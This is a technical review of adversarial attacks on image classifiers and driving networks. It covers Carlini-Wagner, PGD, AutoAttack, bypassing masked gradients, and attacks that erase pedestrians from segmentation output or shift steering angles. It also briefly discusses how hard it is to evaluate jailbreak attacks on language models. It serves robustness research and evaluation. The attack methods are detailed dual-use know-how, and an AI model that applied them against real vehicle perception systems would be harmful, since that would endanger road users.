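An attacker can undo the damage by dividing the score by 100 or by using the gradient of the score itself, which is (300, 400). DeepFool divides the score by the length of this gradient, so it again finds a distance of 100/500 = 0.2. Carlini and Wagner report that DeepFool and L-BFGS failed on distilled networks when they used the softmax outputs, but that L-BFGS worked again with a loss based on the logits. Dividing the logits by T did not make FGSM work, and they could not explain why.

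### The L-BFGS attack rebuilt

Carlini and Wagner built their L2 attack around a loss that does not saturate in this way. For a target class t, it minimises

$$\|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\right) \qquad\qquad x' = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tanh(w) + 1\right)$$

Z stands for the logits. The second term is the same gap between logits that AdvGAN uses, and its gradient stays large even when the probabilities have rounded to 0 and 1. With κ = 10, the target class's logit must exceed every other logit by at least 10, so the network misclassifies the resulting example with high confidence.

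The attack also replaces the pixel limits with a change of variables. The optimiser adjusts w, which can be any number, and the tanh function converts it into a pixel value between 0 and 1. For example, a w of 0.2 gives a pixel value of about 0.6, and a w of 3 gives 0.998. Because every w gives a valid pixel value, Carlini and Wagner could use Adam, a common optimiser that does not handle such limits itself, instead of L-BFGS-B.

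An outer search tries 20 values of c to find the smallest that succeeds, with up to 10,000 optimisation steps for each, so one image can take 200,000 steps. The attack can also start from several random points near the original image to avoid poor local minima.

Carlini and Wagner's attack found a targeted adversarial example for every image they tried on the distilled networks. With distillation, the average L2 distance for random targets rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no value. That is a fair verdict on a defence that had seemed to stop 99.5% of attacks, although the attacker had to change CIFAR-10 images almost twice as much.

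Carlini and Wagner found that high-confidence adversarial examples made for an ordinary network also fooled one trained with defensive distillation. They recommend routinely testing defenses this way, because the examples are made without using the defended network's gradients.

### Attacks adapted to the defence

Other defences besides distillation have also failed. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences whose designers, all at the same machine-learning conference, had claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partly.

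Their main technique substitutes a smoother function for the part of the defence that blocks the gradient, but only when computing the gradient. Suppose a program rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth before passing the image to the toy classifier. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the input gradient is zero. The attacker computes the score with the rounding in place but computes the gradient as if it were absent, which gives (3, 4) again. Darkening both pixels by 0.16 leads to (0.44, 0.34), which the program rounds to (0.4, 0.3), and the score falls to −0.4. The rounding has raised the L∞ distance to the boundary only from 0.143 to 0.15, yet an ordinary gradient attack would fail at any budget.

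If a defence changes the image at random, the gradient from one random version is of little use against the next, so the attacker averages the gradients over many versions.

Athalye and colleagues also list results that should make a tester suspect masking:

- A single step succeeds more often than many small steps.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses.
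- An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some images.

The last result is a warning sign because an attacker with no limit on perturbation size could turn every image into the same plain grey picture. The network would give that picture a single label, which would be wrong for most of the test set. The check can expose a faulty attack as well as a masked gradient. When Cinà and colleagues allowed perturbations of any size, one library's version of L2 DeepFool succeeded on only 84.9% of CIFAR-10 images.

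### Repeating the FGSM step

A loss surface can also mislead FGSM without any rounding, simply by curving. Kurakin and colleagues addressed this in 2016 with the basic iterative method (BIM), which replaces one long step with many short ones and recomputes the gradient after each. PGD does the same and usually starts from a random point within the budget. In both, the update is

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi\left(x_k + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x_k, y))\right)$$

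The step size α is smaller than ε. The projection Π moves any pixel value that is more than ε from its original value, or outside the range 0 to 1, to the nearest permitted value.

Suppose that the score depends on the perturbation (r₁, r₂) as follows, that class A wins when it is positive, and that the L∞ budget is 0.2:

$$f = 0.2 - r_1 - r_2 + 6r_2^2$$

At the start, increasing either value lowers the score, so FGSM moves to (0.2, 0.2). The score there is 0.04 and the attack fails. Repeated steps of 0.05 go as follows:

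| Step | Perturbation | Score | Next direction for r₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0.200 | Up |
| 1 | (0.05, 0.05) | 0.115 | Up |
| 2 | (0.10, 0.10) | 0.060 | Down |
| 3 | (0.15, 0.05) | 0.015 | Up |
| 4 | (0.20, 0.10) | −0.040 | – |

After the second step, the gradient shows that r₂ has gone too far, and the attack moves it back. The attack succeeds within the same budget. A fifth step would take r₁ to 0.25, and the projection would return it to 0.2.

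The difference is large on real networks, especially for targeted attacks. Carlini and Wagner looked for the smallest ε at which FGSM and the iterative attack made the network predict a randomly chosen class, and compared both with an L∞ version of their own attack. The table gives the average L∞ norm of the successful perturbations, with the success rate in brackets.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
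|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.26 (42%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.064 (2%) |
| Repeated steps | 0.19 (100%) | 0.014 (100%) | 0.01 (99%) |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.16 (100%) | 0.013 (100%) | 0.006 (100%) |

The averages make FGSM look more effective than it was, because they leave out the images on which it failed at every ε. On ImageNet, a test with targeted FGSM would have made the network look almost perfectly robust, although the other two attacks reached the target class on practically every image.

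PGD also changed how researchers train robust networks. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Madry, Makelov and colleagues described adversarial training as two nested problems:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|r\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon} J(\theta, x+r, y)\right]$$

For each batch, PGD approximates the inner maximum, and the trainer then updates the weights to lower the loss on the resulting images. With seven attack steps, each update requires about eight times as many gradient computations as ordinary training. Researchers kept returning to single-step training, despite its collapses, because it requires less computation. The network from the 2017 work has held up well under a much stronger set of attacks, with a robust accuracy of 44.04% on CIFAR-10 and 87.14% accuracy on unaltered images, according to RobustBench.

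### AutoAttack

PGD still leaves the tester to choose a step size, a number of steps and a loss, and a poor choice makes the defended network look better. Croce and Hein, who also developed FAB, introduced AutoAttack in 2020 to remove these choices. It runs a fixed set of attacks and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail:

1. APGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size, maximises the cross-entropy loss. It starts with large steps and halves them when progress slows, returning to the best point found so far.
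2. A targeted APGD tries several wrong classes in turn with a different loss.
3. A targeted version of FAB looks for the smallest perturbation.
4. Square Attack changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help. It uses the network's scores but no gradients, so it can succeed where the gradients are masked.

The loss in the second attack is a variant of the difference of logits ratio. In its untargeted form, for a correct class y and logits sorted from highest to lowest as z₍₁₎, z₍₂₎, z₍₃₎ and so on, it is

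$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

If the correct class has a logit of 5 and the next two have 3 and 1, the ratio is −2/4 = −0.5. Logits of 500, 300 and 100 also give −0.5, so the large logits of a distilled network would not make this loss vanish.

Fixed attack settings make results comparable, but no fixed settings suit every defence. RobustBench therefore lists two figures for each network, its accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy anyone has demonstrated. The next table shows some CIFAR-10 entries as of April 2026, all with an L∞ budget of 8/255 or very close to it.

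| Network or defence | Unaltered images | AutoAttack | Lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large network trained with 300 million synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| The same network with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Neural ODE with stable equilibrium points | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| PGD training from 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28% | 18.50% | 7.40% |
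| Jacobian regularisation | 93.79% | 0.26% | 0.26% |
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

MeanSparse, which removes small variations from a network's internal features, seems to add 1.6 percentage points to the leading network's accuracy under attack. But under APGD with an approximate gradient, the network does slightly worse with MeanSparse than without it. On CIFAR-100, an adapted attack also lowers MeanSparse's accuracy from 44.78% to 42.25%, below another network's 42.66%, according to RobustBench.

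The neural ODE lost seven points to adversarial examples made for the network its designers had based it on. For k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the strongest units in each layer active, 30 restarts of the gradient-free Square Attack contributed to the lower figure. Both results match warning signs of masked gradients.

### How robust the best networks are

The leading network has a robust accuracy of 73.71%, about 30 points higher than the 2017 network, and is also more accurate on unaltered images. The attacks still make it misclassify about a fifth of the images it would otherwise classify correctly. Much of the progress has come from larger networks and more training data. One training method on the list reaches 67.31% with 20 million synthetic images, and 70.69% with 50 million and a larger network.

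The newest entries in the CIFAR-10 ranking date from 2024. Progress may have slowed, or fewer researchers may be submitting their results. ImageNet has a separate ranking with a smaller usual L∞ budget of 4/255, so percentages from the two datasets are not comparable.

High scores on the benchmark are also weak evidence of robustness to other kinds of change to an image. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that AutoAttack's perturbations at 8/255 are unrealistically strong, because people and simple detection programs can spot them. This is a good objection to using the score to predict how a network will perform against real attacks. It matters less for comparing defences, since a network that fails on perturbations within a simple, well-defined limit has a weakness whether or not anyone would notice them.

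### Testing the attacks

Attacks need testing too, because a weak attack makes any network look more robust than it is. For AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues gave each attack the same limit of 2,000 passes through the network per image, counting forward and backward passes separately. They then took the smallest perturbation that any attack had found for each image and compared every attack with these best known results.

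Their score, called optimality, uses the curve of robust accuracy against the budget. A weak attack leaves more area under this curve. If A is the area under an attack's curve, A* the area under the best known one, a the accuracy on unaltered images and ε₀ the budget at which the best known accuracy reaches zero, the score is

$$\xi = \frac{a\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{a\,\varepsilon_0 - A^*}$$

Suppose a test has two images, both correctly classified, whose smallest known perturbations are 0.1 and 0.3. Then ε₀ is 0.3 and A* is 0.2. An attack that finds perturbations of 0.2 and 0.3 has an area of 0.25, so its optimality is 0.05/0.10, or 50%, although it fooled the network on both images.

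The table gives average L∞ results on five CIFAR-10 networks, most of them defended.

| Attack | Optimality | Backward passes per image |
|---|---|---|
| APGD | 97.5% | 755 |
| BIM | 94.6% | 989 |
| FGSM | 62.9% | 20 |
| DeepFool | 46.8% | 128 |

FGSM outperforms DeepFool in this test, whereas Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found the reverse. Two likely reasons are that their comparison used a single ε per network and that DeepFool makes large errors on some defended networks. In L2, the two attacks perform about equally, at 37.9% for the L2 version of FGSM and 40.6% for DeepFool.

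Neither FGSM nor DeepFool is good enough to support a claim of robustness, but both are useful. FGSM needs so little computation that a tester can run it first, and a defence that fails against it needs no further testing. It also generates training examples quickly, and PGD uses its step repeatedly. DeepFool gives a quick estimate of the distance to the decision boundary, which is often enough to compare ordinary networks. SuperDeepFool and the method for finding universal perturbations also use DeepFool's steps.

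Two implementations of the same attack can differ as much as two different attacks. On CIFAR-10, the original APGD code scored 90.9% in L1, while the version in ART, a widely used library, scored about 26%. ART used five random starts by default instead of one, so the attack used up its passes before it could try smaller budgets. On ImageNet in L∞, two versions of APGD with different default losses scored 97% and 39.1%. Cinà and colleagues also found coding errors that made some attacks crash.

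### Why evaluation is getting harder

According to the home page of the RobustBench ranking, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, there are more than 2,000 papers on the subject, but it is still unclear which approaches really work. In *Position*, a paper presented at a leading machine-learning conference in 2026, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe robustness to small perturbations as a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved after a decade of research. They argue that the field has since moved on to problems that are harder to measure.

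Attacks are harder to evaluate on large language models than on image classifiers. For an image classifier, a tester can limit how much an attack may change the image, use the gradient to find an attack, and count the wrong labels. These automated attacks find worse cases than people do. An attacker who wants a language model to produce harmful text can write anything, so no such limit applies. Text consists of separate symbols, which makes gradients less useful, and attacks written by people still outperform automated ones. Deciding whether an answer is harmful takes judgement, and testers often leave this to another language model, which also makes mistakes. Companies also update their models without notice, so nobody can reliably repeat a test.

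Rando and colleagues note that some researchers see the difficulty as a sign of progress, because the field has finally turned to real security problems. Others argue that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true on average but see little improvement in the worst case, which is what a determined attacker looks for. They recommend that researchers who want to advance scientific understanding study narrow, formally defined problems, such as small perturbations of images.

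Part of this argument also applies to vehicles. A tester who has only the cameras and the finished car cannot access the network's gradients, and the manufacturer may change the software between tests.

### What a test report should state

The right test depends on its purpose. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) separates defending a system against a real adversary from measuring the progress of machine learning. For the first purpose, the report has to describe what the adversary can do and what harm would follow. For the second, a standard budget is enough, provided that other researchers can repeat the test. In either case, the reader needs the following details:

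| Detail | Why the result depends on it |
|---|---|
| Norm and budget | The same perturbation can be small in one norm and large in another |
| Test images and accuracy without an attack | A small sample gives an imprecise result, and ordinary errors count against robust accuracy |
| Attack, loss and program version | Two versions of one attack can differ by more than 50 points in optimality |
| Number of steps and step size | One long step can miss examples that several short ones find |
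| Restarts | An attack that fails from one starting point may succeed from another |
| Adaptation to the defence | A standard attack may fail only because the defence blocks its gradients |

Robust accuracy measured on only a few images is imprecise. In a worked example for the RobustBench software, a network tested on 50 CIFAR-10 images has a robust accuracy of 58% under PGD and 54% under APGD, a difference of two images. With 50 images, chance alone produces a standard error of about seven percentage points in each result, compared with half a point for the full set of 10,000.

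If the attack program keeps its best result and has no fixed limit on computation, adding steps and restarts cannot weaken the attack. A tester should therefore keep adding them until the model's accuracy stops falling, and report the point at which it stopped. *Securing Connected & Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), a survey of vehicle security, also recommends tuning each attack for the best performance and testing with random noise and a wider range of threats.

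The leading CIFAR-10 network correctly classifies 93.68% of the 10,000 test images when they are unaltered and 73.71% under standard AutoAttack with an L∞ budget of 8/255. No adapted attack is known to have produced a lower result. A summary should give these figures and conditions rather than just call the network "robust to adversarial attacks". A report on a new defence should also explain how the testers tried to get around it, because an attack designed before the defence existed may miss weaknesses that an informed attacker would find.

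## Digital attacks on driving networks

The rankings and tests described so far mostly concern networks that give a whole image one label, but a vehicle needs more than that. In *Securing DNN for smart vehicles*, Almutairi and Barnawi (2023) divide an automated vehicle into three layers. Sensors such as cameras, radar and lidar collect data, neural networks interpret it, and a decision layer controls the driving. A digital attack changes the camera's image before it reaches the network.

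Researchers have attacked networks that classify road signs, draw boxes around objects, label every pixel of a scene or output a steering angle. The methods are largely the same, but the loss and the criterion for a successful attack depend on the task.

### What the attacker changes for each task

A sign classifier works like any other image classifier, so FGSM, DeepFool and the L-BFGS attack apply directly. A detector also has to locate objects, and an image can contain many of them. YOLOv8, a widely used detector, finds them all in one pass and trains on a weighted sum:

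$$L = \lambda_{\text{box}} L_{\text{box}} + \lambda_{\text{cls}} L_{\text{cls}} + \lambda_{\text{dfl}} L_{\text{dfl}}$$

The first term is large when predicted boxes overlap poorly with the true ones, the second when the classes are wrong, and the third when the edges of the boxes are imprecise. FGSM can follow the gradient of this sum, but the attacker can't tell in advance whether the detector will miss a car, misclassify it or draw a false box beside it. Testers therefore report precision, the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall, the share of real objects that the detector finds. If a street contains ten objects and the detector draws eight boxes, six of them correct, precision is 75% and recall is 60%.

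A segmentation network assigns a class to each pixel, so the attacker averages one loss per pixel:

$$J(\theta, x+r, m) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i(\theta, x+r, m_i)$$

Here m is a map with one label for each of the N pixels. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a false map, such as one that labels a pedestrian's pixels as road, and lowers the loss for that map.

Steering is a regression task, which means that the network outputs a number instead of a class. Any perturbation is likely to change the number a little, so an attack needs an error threshold Δ to define success. The usual loss is the squared error, and its input gradient is

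$$\nabla_x \left(f(x) - y\right)^2 = 2\left(f(x) - y\right)\nabla f(x)$$

An attacker on the road does not know the correct steering angle y. Using the network's own prediction f(x) as y makes the gradient zero, so FGSM has no direction in which to change the image. Using a shifted angle, f(x) + Δ, as the target avoids this.

Suppose the toy function 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2.8 is a steering model. For the input (0.6, 0.5), it outputs 1.0. To change the output by a threshold of 0.3, the attacker needs an L2 perturbation of 0.3/5 = 0.06 or an L∞ perturbation of 0.3/7 ≈ 0.043.

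### Traffic signs

Most digital tests on signs use one of two public datasets. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) has 43 classes, with about 39,000 training images and 12,000 test images. LISA contains American signs. *Evaluating the Impact of Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classification* (2025) reports that accuracy on LISA images in 47 classes falls sharply under FGSM and PGD as the perturbation grows.

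In *FAdeML*, Khalid, Hanif and colleagues (2018) compared L-BFGS, FGSM and repeated FGSM on a VGGNet, a standard image classifier, trained on the German signs. They chose five targeted misclassifications, including a stop sign as a 60 km/h limit and a left turn as a right turn, and all three attacks achieved all five. *Security for Machine Learning-based Systems* (2018) also demonstrates L-BFGS and FGSM on a VGGNet trained on these signs, with a stop sign classified as a 60 km/h limit. These demonstrations show that the attacks can cause such errors, but five hand-picked cases are too few to give a success rate or rank the attacks.

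Khalid and colleagues then placed a smoothing filter in front of the network, as many camera systems do. The filter replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbourhood. If an attack raises one pixel by ε and lowers the next by ε, averaging the two cancels the change. The filters restored the original class in all the tests, although the network became less confident. Smoothing had the strongest effect on L-BFGS, while countering repeated FGSM required heavier smoothing. Averaging over more than about 32 neighbours blurred the signs themselves and reduced accuracy.

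An averaging filter protects the network only if the attacker ignores it. Khalid and colleagues included the filter in the optimisation, and the resulting perturbations misled the network even after smoothing. Gradients pass through the filter, so the attacker can treat it as another layer of the network.

Attacks on sign classifiers do not always require the weights. *Building Robust Deep Neural Networks for Road Sign Detection* (2017) describes FGSM examples that fooled a second network whose design and weights the attackers had not used. Kumar, Vishnu and colleagues (2021), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicle Technology*, instead query the target for its class probabilities. Their attack has four steps:

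1. Find the wrong class with the highest probability.
2. Add a small change in a random direction and query the network again.
3. Keep the change if that class has become more likely, and otherwise try the opposite change.
4. If neither helps, draw a new direction and continue until the label changes.

Suppose the network gives a stop sign a probability of 0.90 for "stop" and 0.07 for "yield". SimBA, an earlier attack, works by lowering the 0.90, whereas this one works by raising the 0.07. Kumar and colleagues report that it needs fewer rounds than SimBA on a network with 96% accuracy on unaltered images. It requires access to the probabilities, which a finished car need not reveal to an outsider.

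The evidence from traffic signs is also narrower than the number of papers suggests. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2023) lists many studies that use German signs and a few small networks. Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024) criticise this repetition in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*. They test more general network designs and separate the choice of network from the choice of dataset, which earlier work had usually tied together.

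### Object detection from the cloud

Some proposed vehicles send their camera images to a remote server, which runs the large networks and returns driving commands. Al Islam and El-Wakeel (2026) built a small version of this system for *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Driving Systems*. A Duckiebot, a toy-sized robot car, sent 640-by-640-pixel frames to a server running the YOLOv8 object detector. The detector was trained on part of a set of 2,414 labelled images of the robot's miniature streets.

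They ran FGSM and PGD on the server, just before the detector. PGD took ten steps of 0.01. The table shows the results at the largest perturbation budget, ε = 0.04.

| Images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| FGSM | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| PGD | 0.22 | 0.15 |

Under PGD with a perturbation budget of ε = 0.04, the detector missed 85% of the objects, compared with 32% on clean images. At half that budget, FGSM mostly made the detector mistake objects for background, while PGD also made it classify stop signs and traffic lights as vehicles. Al Islam and El-Wakeel equate ε = 0.04 with 8/255, but 8/255 is 0.031, so their attack was somewhat stronger than the usual 8/255 attack.

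The researchers measured the robot's driving only under a different attack, which delayed or dropped network traffic. With a delay of 150 milliseconds, the robot failed to stop at all three stop signs on its track, and with 250 milliseconds it left its lane. Altered pixels made the robot miss 85% of objects, which would probably make it drive badly too, but the researchers did not measure how badly.

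### Erasing pedestrians from a scene

In *The Vulnerability of Semantic Segmentation Networks to Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Driving* (2021), Bär, Löhdefink and colleagues attacked ICNet, a segmentation network that can process about 20 large images per second. They used Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes from Germany and elsewhere with a label for every pixel.

The standard score for segmentation is the mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, it divides the number of correctly marked pixels by the number that the network, the true map or both assign to the class, then averages the results over all classes. If a pedestrian covers 100 pixels and the network marks 90 of them as pedestrian, plus 10 pixels of road, the score for that class is 90/110, or 82%.

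One attack takes the network's map of pixel labels and removes a chosen class, such as pedestrians. It gives each pedestrian pixel the label of the nearest pixel from another class, which fills the gap with plausible road or pavement. Repeated gradient steps then alter the image to push the network's output towards this false map, with an L∞ limit of 10 brightness levels. Because the attack builds a new map for each frame, the false scene moves with the real one. In the published examples, the pedestrians or cars disappear from the network's output while everything else stays in place.

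The second attack, Fast Feature Fool, produces one universal perturbation for all images. The attacker needs access to the network but no street scenes. The attacker feeds only the perturbation into the network and adjusts it to maximize the activity in every layer, because a pattern with such strong effects should drown out the real image.

The table gives the mIoU on the Cityscapes validation images with and without two filters, non-local means and image quilting. Non-local means averages each pixel with others whose surroundings look similar. Image quilting rebuilds the picture from a stock of a million small patches taken from clean images.

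| Attack | No filter | Non-local means | Quilting | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | – | – | – |
| Removing pedestrians or cars | 57.6% | 60.2% | 61.2% | 63.3% |
| Universal perturbation | 4.6% | 25.7% | 18.8% | 46.0% |

Removing the pedestrians lowers the mIoU in this table by only about ten points, but it leaves a believable street. The universal perturbation lowers it far more, but a vehicle's software could easily notice that the whole scene had turned to nonsense. The mIoU understates the danger of missing pedestrians because it gives equal weight to each of the 19 classes scored in Cityscapes. If the score for pedestrians fell from 67% to zero and nothing else changed, the mIoU would drop by just 3.5 points. A safety test should therefore report how many pedestrians the network misses.

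Neither attack took the filters into account, so the last three columns probably overstate the protection. Bär and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have bypassed such filters by approximating their gradients. They also found that a single large step towards the least likely classes did more damage than many small steps. This can indicate that the multi-step attack is failing for technical reasons. Earlier researchers did not see the effect on a second dataset, so they suspected a peculiarity of Cityscapes instead.

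### Five attacks on three steering models

*An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models*, by Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2020), is the broadest of these comparisons for steering. They trained three networks on 33,805 road images from Udacity, an online school that had run a public steering contest, and tested them on another 5,614. Each network takes one 128-by-128-pixel image and outputs a steering angle on a scale from −1 to 1.

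The networks were Epoch, a contest entry with 34 million weights; Nvidia's DAVE-2, with 6 million; and a VGG16 with 68 million that the researchers had adapted from image classification. Their root-mean-square errors were between 0.091 and 0.106. A model that always steers straight ahead would score 0.207, so the networks had learned something about steering but were far from perfect.

Deng and colleagues count an attack as successful if it moves the predicted angle by more than 0.3. This is about three times the networks' ordinary error, and a deviation of this size, drawn onto a road scene, clearly takes the car in the wrong direction. Raising the threshold to 0.3 hardly changes the success rates of AdvGAN and the universal attack, but raising it further lowers the rates of all five attacks.

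The five attacks are:

- iterated targeted FGSM, with five steps and ε set to 0.01
- an optimisation attack in the style of Szegedy and colleagues, which uses Adam and minimises the size of the perturbation plus the loss for the angle f(x) + Δ
- a universal version of the optimisation attack, built up image by image as in the DeepFool-based method
- AdvGAN, trained with the loss for the same shifted angle
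- a universal version of AdvGAN, whose generator produces one perturbation for all images.

They left out DeepFool because it relies on a decision boundary, which a steering model does not have. But an error threshold could serve as one. DeepFool's two-class formula would then find the nearest point at which the steering angle has changed by 0.3, as in the toy example.

The table shows the white-box success rates and the computing time that each attack added per image.

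| Attack | Epoch | DAVE-2 | VGG16 | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated FGSM | 59.2% | 31.8% | 16.2% | 42–62 ms |
| Optimisation | 91.2% | 99.3% | 95.8% | 105–244 ms |
| Universal optimisation | 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% | None measurable |
| AdvGAN | 100% | 99.5% | 98.0% | 5–6 ms |
| Universal AdvGAN | 99.8% | 96.4% | 96.3% | None measurable |

Iterated FGSM averages 36%, and the other four attacks average 98%. The attacks had different limits, so this gap doesn't show that FGSM is a weak method for attacking steering. Iterated FGSM took five steps of 0.01, which can change a pixel by at most 0.05, while AdvGAN's limit was 0.3, nearly a third of the range from black to white.

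AdvGAN's perturbations resemble lane markings, which Deng and colleagues take as a sign that it has learned which image features the networks use. Its speed is also an advantage, because a camera running at 20 frames per second leaves 50 milliseconds for each image. The optimisation attack is too slow to use live at that rate, and iterated FGSM is at the limit.

### Why the attacks hardly transferred

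In the black-box test, the attacker prepares the attack on one steering model and uses it against another. Deng and colleagues tested only three attacks this way, because iterated FGSM and the optimisation attack require access to the target model for every new image.

| Prepared on → used against | Universal optimisation | AdvGAN | Universal AdvGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch → DAVE-2 | 5.4% | 0.1% | 3.7% |
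| Epoch → VGG16 | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| DAVE-2 → Epoch | 9.8% | 2.5% | 6.4% |
| DAVE-2 → VGG16 | 2.6% | 0.4% | 8.4% |
| VGG16 → Epoch | 3.9% | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| VGG16 → DAVE-2 | 30.0% | 0.1% | 1.7% |

The average transfer success rate is about 4%, far below the rates that researchers often report for classifiers. Deng and colleagues suggest that steering models trained on the same data may learn less similar functions than classifiers do. A simpler explanation is that the two kinds of attack have different success criteria. A transferred perturbation fools a classifier if it pushes the image just across a decision boundary, but here it has to shift the second model's steering angle by at least 0.3, so a shift of 0.2 would count as a failure.

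They also conclude that attacks made on the largest network, VGG16, transfer best. That conclusion depends on the single result of 30.0%. Without it, the attacks made on VGG16 average 1.5%, slightly less than those made on Epoch.

Deng and colleagues advise manufacturers to keep the details of a driving model secret. Secrecy does make an attack harder, but the 4% figure applies to an attacker who never queries the target. AdvGAN succeeded much more often against black-box classifiers once the attacker could train a copy on the target's outputs. Deng and colleagues did not test this on steering, though they warn that attackers can extract information from a model.

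### Four defences

No defence stopped all five attacks. At best, adversarial training reduced the success rate of iterated FGSM from 59.2% to 39.3% on Epoch and from 16.2% to 3.1% on VGG16. The other four attacks still succeeded at least 89.5% of the time on every retrained network, including those trained on examples from the same attack.

Deng and colleagues tested defensive distillation by training a second network to reproduce both the first network's steering angles and the activity of its last hidden layer. On Epoch, this reduced the success rate of iterated FGSM from about 60% to nearly 10% and weakened the optimisation attack. It did little against AdvGAN or the universal attacks. Since distillation can protect a classifier by hiding its gradients, the improvement may not last against an attacker who adapts.

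The third defence monitors the car's computer for unusual activity. Iterated FGSM and the optimisation attack increased graphics processor use by 17 to 36 percentage points, which a monitoring program could detect. AdvGAN and the universal attacks, which are best suited to a moving car, increased it by about one point, so they are the hardest to detect this way.

The last defence, feature squeezing, simplifies each image and raises an alarm if this changes the predicted steering angle by more than a threshold. One version reduces every colour channel from 256 brightness levels to 16, and another smooths the image. A threshold of 0.01 caught almost every attack but also flagged 40% of ordinary images. A threshold of 0.05 caught 78% of attacks and flagged 5% of ordinary images. At 20 frames per second, that is an average of one false alarm every second, too many for a car to brake at each one.

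Deng and colleagues did not test attacks designed to evade feature squeezing. They argue that such attacks take 20 to 30 seconds per image even on MNIST, which is too slow for a moving car. This argument does not apply to universal perturbations, which an attacker can compute in advance.

### How large is a steering error?

*Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?* by Chernikova, Oprea and colleagues (2019) shows how much the choice of measure matters. They turned steering into a classification task by sorting the Udacity steering angles into left, straight and right. They then used the Carlini and Wagner attack on 300 images to make the model classify each one as each of the two wrong directions.

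On the Epoch model, a perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.82 was enough for the attack to succeed on every image. Spread over the 49,152 values of a 128 by 128 colour image, that is slightly less than one brightness step per value. On a model based on Nvidia's design, the attack needed a norm of 121.01. Chernikova and colleagues suggest that this model is more robust because it is more complex.

The second figure is hard to believe. On their stated scale from 0 to 1, it would change each value by more than half the range from black to white, yet they describe the altered images as very similar to the originals. If the Nvidia-style model instead received values from 0 to 255, a norm of 121 would change each value by about half a brightness step, and this model would be the easier one to fool. The results of Deng and colleagues do not clearly support the complexity explanation either, because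 their DAVE-2 had less than a fifth as many weights as Epoch but resisted iterated FGSM better.

Chernikova and colleagues attacked steering-angle predictions by maximising the squared error. Across 100 images, this error grew by a median factor of 2.43 and a maximum factor of 69. The factor exceeded 20 for a tenth of the images.

The angles behind these factors are small. The largest squared error under attack was 0.014, which corresponds to about 3 degrees at the dataset's scaling of 25 degrees per unit. Before the attack, the largest error on these images was about 1 degree. The model's average squared error on ordinary data was 0.03, or more than 4 degrees, so it apparently did unusually well on the chosen images. A fixed threshold like that of Deng and colleagues is a clearer measure than a ratio, because dividing by a tiny original error can make even a small change look large.

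Both studies also used recorded images. When a real car drifts to one side, its camera records a different view in the next frame, and the steering model may correct the error. The model may fail to correct it if a universal perturbation pushes the predicted steering in the same direction in every frame. Only a test in which the model steers a real or simulated car can show which happens.

### Models that plan or explain

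Deng and colleagues left out the three best models in the Udacity ranking, which process video instead of single images. Newer end-to-end models turn camera images into a planned path. An attacker can still compute an input gradient, but a tester has to decide what counts as a failure, such as a path that ends a certain distance from the original or a crash in a simulator.

Attacks on vision-language driving models are harder to evaluate because these models describe the scene or choose a manoeuvre in words. The attacker adds up the losses of the words in a chosen sentence, such as an instruction to keep driving, and changes the image to lower the total. FGSM and PGD still work because the image is still a list of numbers. However, the model's sentence can change without changing its meaning, as when "slow down" becomes "reduce speed". A test that counts every changed sentence as a success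 would exaggerate the danger, so the tester has to judge the resulting action.

### Testing with artificial snow

Generative models can also test a driving network without an attacker. In DeepRoad (2018), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues used one to change the weather in road scenes. They trained the model on separate collections of clear and snowy scenes because photographs of the same moment in sunshine and in snow do not exist. The GAN-based model has an encoder and a generator for each kind of weather, and the encoders convert images into a shared latent space.

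To add snow, the program encodes a clear image and passes the latent vector to the snow generator. It then compares the steering angles for the two images:

$$|f(x) - f(T(x))| \leq \Delta$$

Changing the weather in a driving image does not move the road, so the predicted steering angle should stay nearly the same. A tester can check this without knowing the correct angle, an approach software engineers call metamorphic testing. DeepRoad applied it with rain and found thousands of inconsistent predictions in steering models from the Udacity contest.

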